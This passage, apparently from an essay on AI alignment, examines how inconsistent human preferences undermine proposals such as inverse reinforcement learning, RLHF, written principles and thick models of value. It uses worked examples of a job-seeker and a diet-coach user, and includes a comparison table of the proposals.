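Edelman and colleagues are equally critical of written principles with no further structure, and count Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec as examples. Suppose a system is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help him pass, refusing would help him learn, and explaining the concepts might do a little of both. The instruction to be helpful does not specify which response to give. If the developers later add "but be safe", it is hard to predict how the two instructions will interact.

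This is a good objection to a short list of virtues. A longer document could supply some of the missing structure with priority rules and worked examples, but its drafters would then have to resolve the conflict themselves by deciding which value gives way.

Thick models have a similar drawback, because they need a theory of what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues point out that economists who correct people's preferences for bias rely on outside judgements, for example about what "full information" means. Their proposal openly relies on such judgements too. One version counts only criteria that are part of living well, and excludes those that merely serve another goal, such as acquiring wealth.

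Apply that to the job-seeker. Pay is a means to other things, so it drops out and leaves two criteria:

| Job | Meaning | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

B is now better than A on both meaning and free time. C offers less meaning but more free time than either, so it is neither better nor worse than them overall. Her circle has gone because the theory removed money, which she was using to choose and may have good reasons for wanting. A careful interviewer would ask what the money was for, perhaps a home near her parents, and put that in the table instead, which could restore the circle. Whether her values are inconsistent would then depend partly on the theory the interviewer used to describe them.

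Edelman and colleagues say that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The argument for them is that they lead to better questions, but it is not yet known how consistent the answers will be.

### The proposals compared

The table summarizes which proposals each reading undermines. The row on roles covers cases where people have already agreed on a standard, since the row on fair process covers how they might reach one.

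| Proposal | Errors | Constructed preferences | Value conflict | Contradictory principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) | Harder | Undermined as stated | Undermined as stated | Undermined as stated |
| Assistance games | Harder | Undermined as stated | Harder | Undermined as stated |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Harder | Undermined as stated | Undermined as stated | Undermined as stated |
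| Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) | Unaffected | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Following instructions | Unaffected | Unaffected | Harder | Harder |
| Serving intentions | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Standards for a role | Unaffected | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Fair process | Harder | Harder | Unaffected | Harder |
| Richer models of value | Unaffected | Harder | Harder | Harder |

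The proposals most undermined are the three that try to infer preferences from what people do or say, which are also the methods researchers have developed furthest. The others are less affected, largely because they assume less about people's preferences. Several of them are also much vaguer about what an AI should do, and a proposal is harder to undermine with facts when its requirements have not yet been specified exactly.

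They also leave someone to choose the instruction, the role, the process or the theory of value, and a person's inconsistency can reappear in that choice. Suppose the woman with the sweets can sign up for an AI snack-delivery service or an AI diet coach. The delivery service should bring what she orders, and the coach should help her eat fewer sweets. Neither has to decide whether she is weak-willed or has a sweet tooth, because she settled that when she signed up.

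But she will probably sign up when there are no sweets on her desk. Like the television viewer who schedules early nights a month ahead, she may then prefer an option she will later resent. The coach's designers have to decide how much notice she must give to cancel. If they hold her to her decision, they favor the preference she had in advance, and if they let her cancel whenever she likes, they favor the one she has in front of the bowl.
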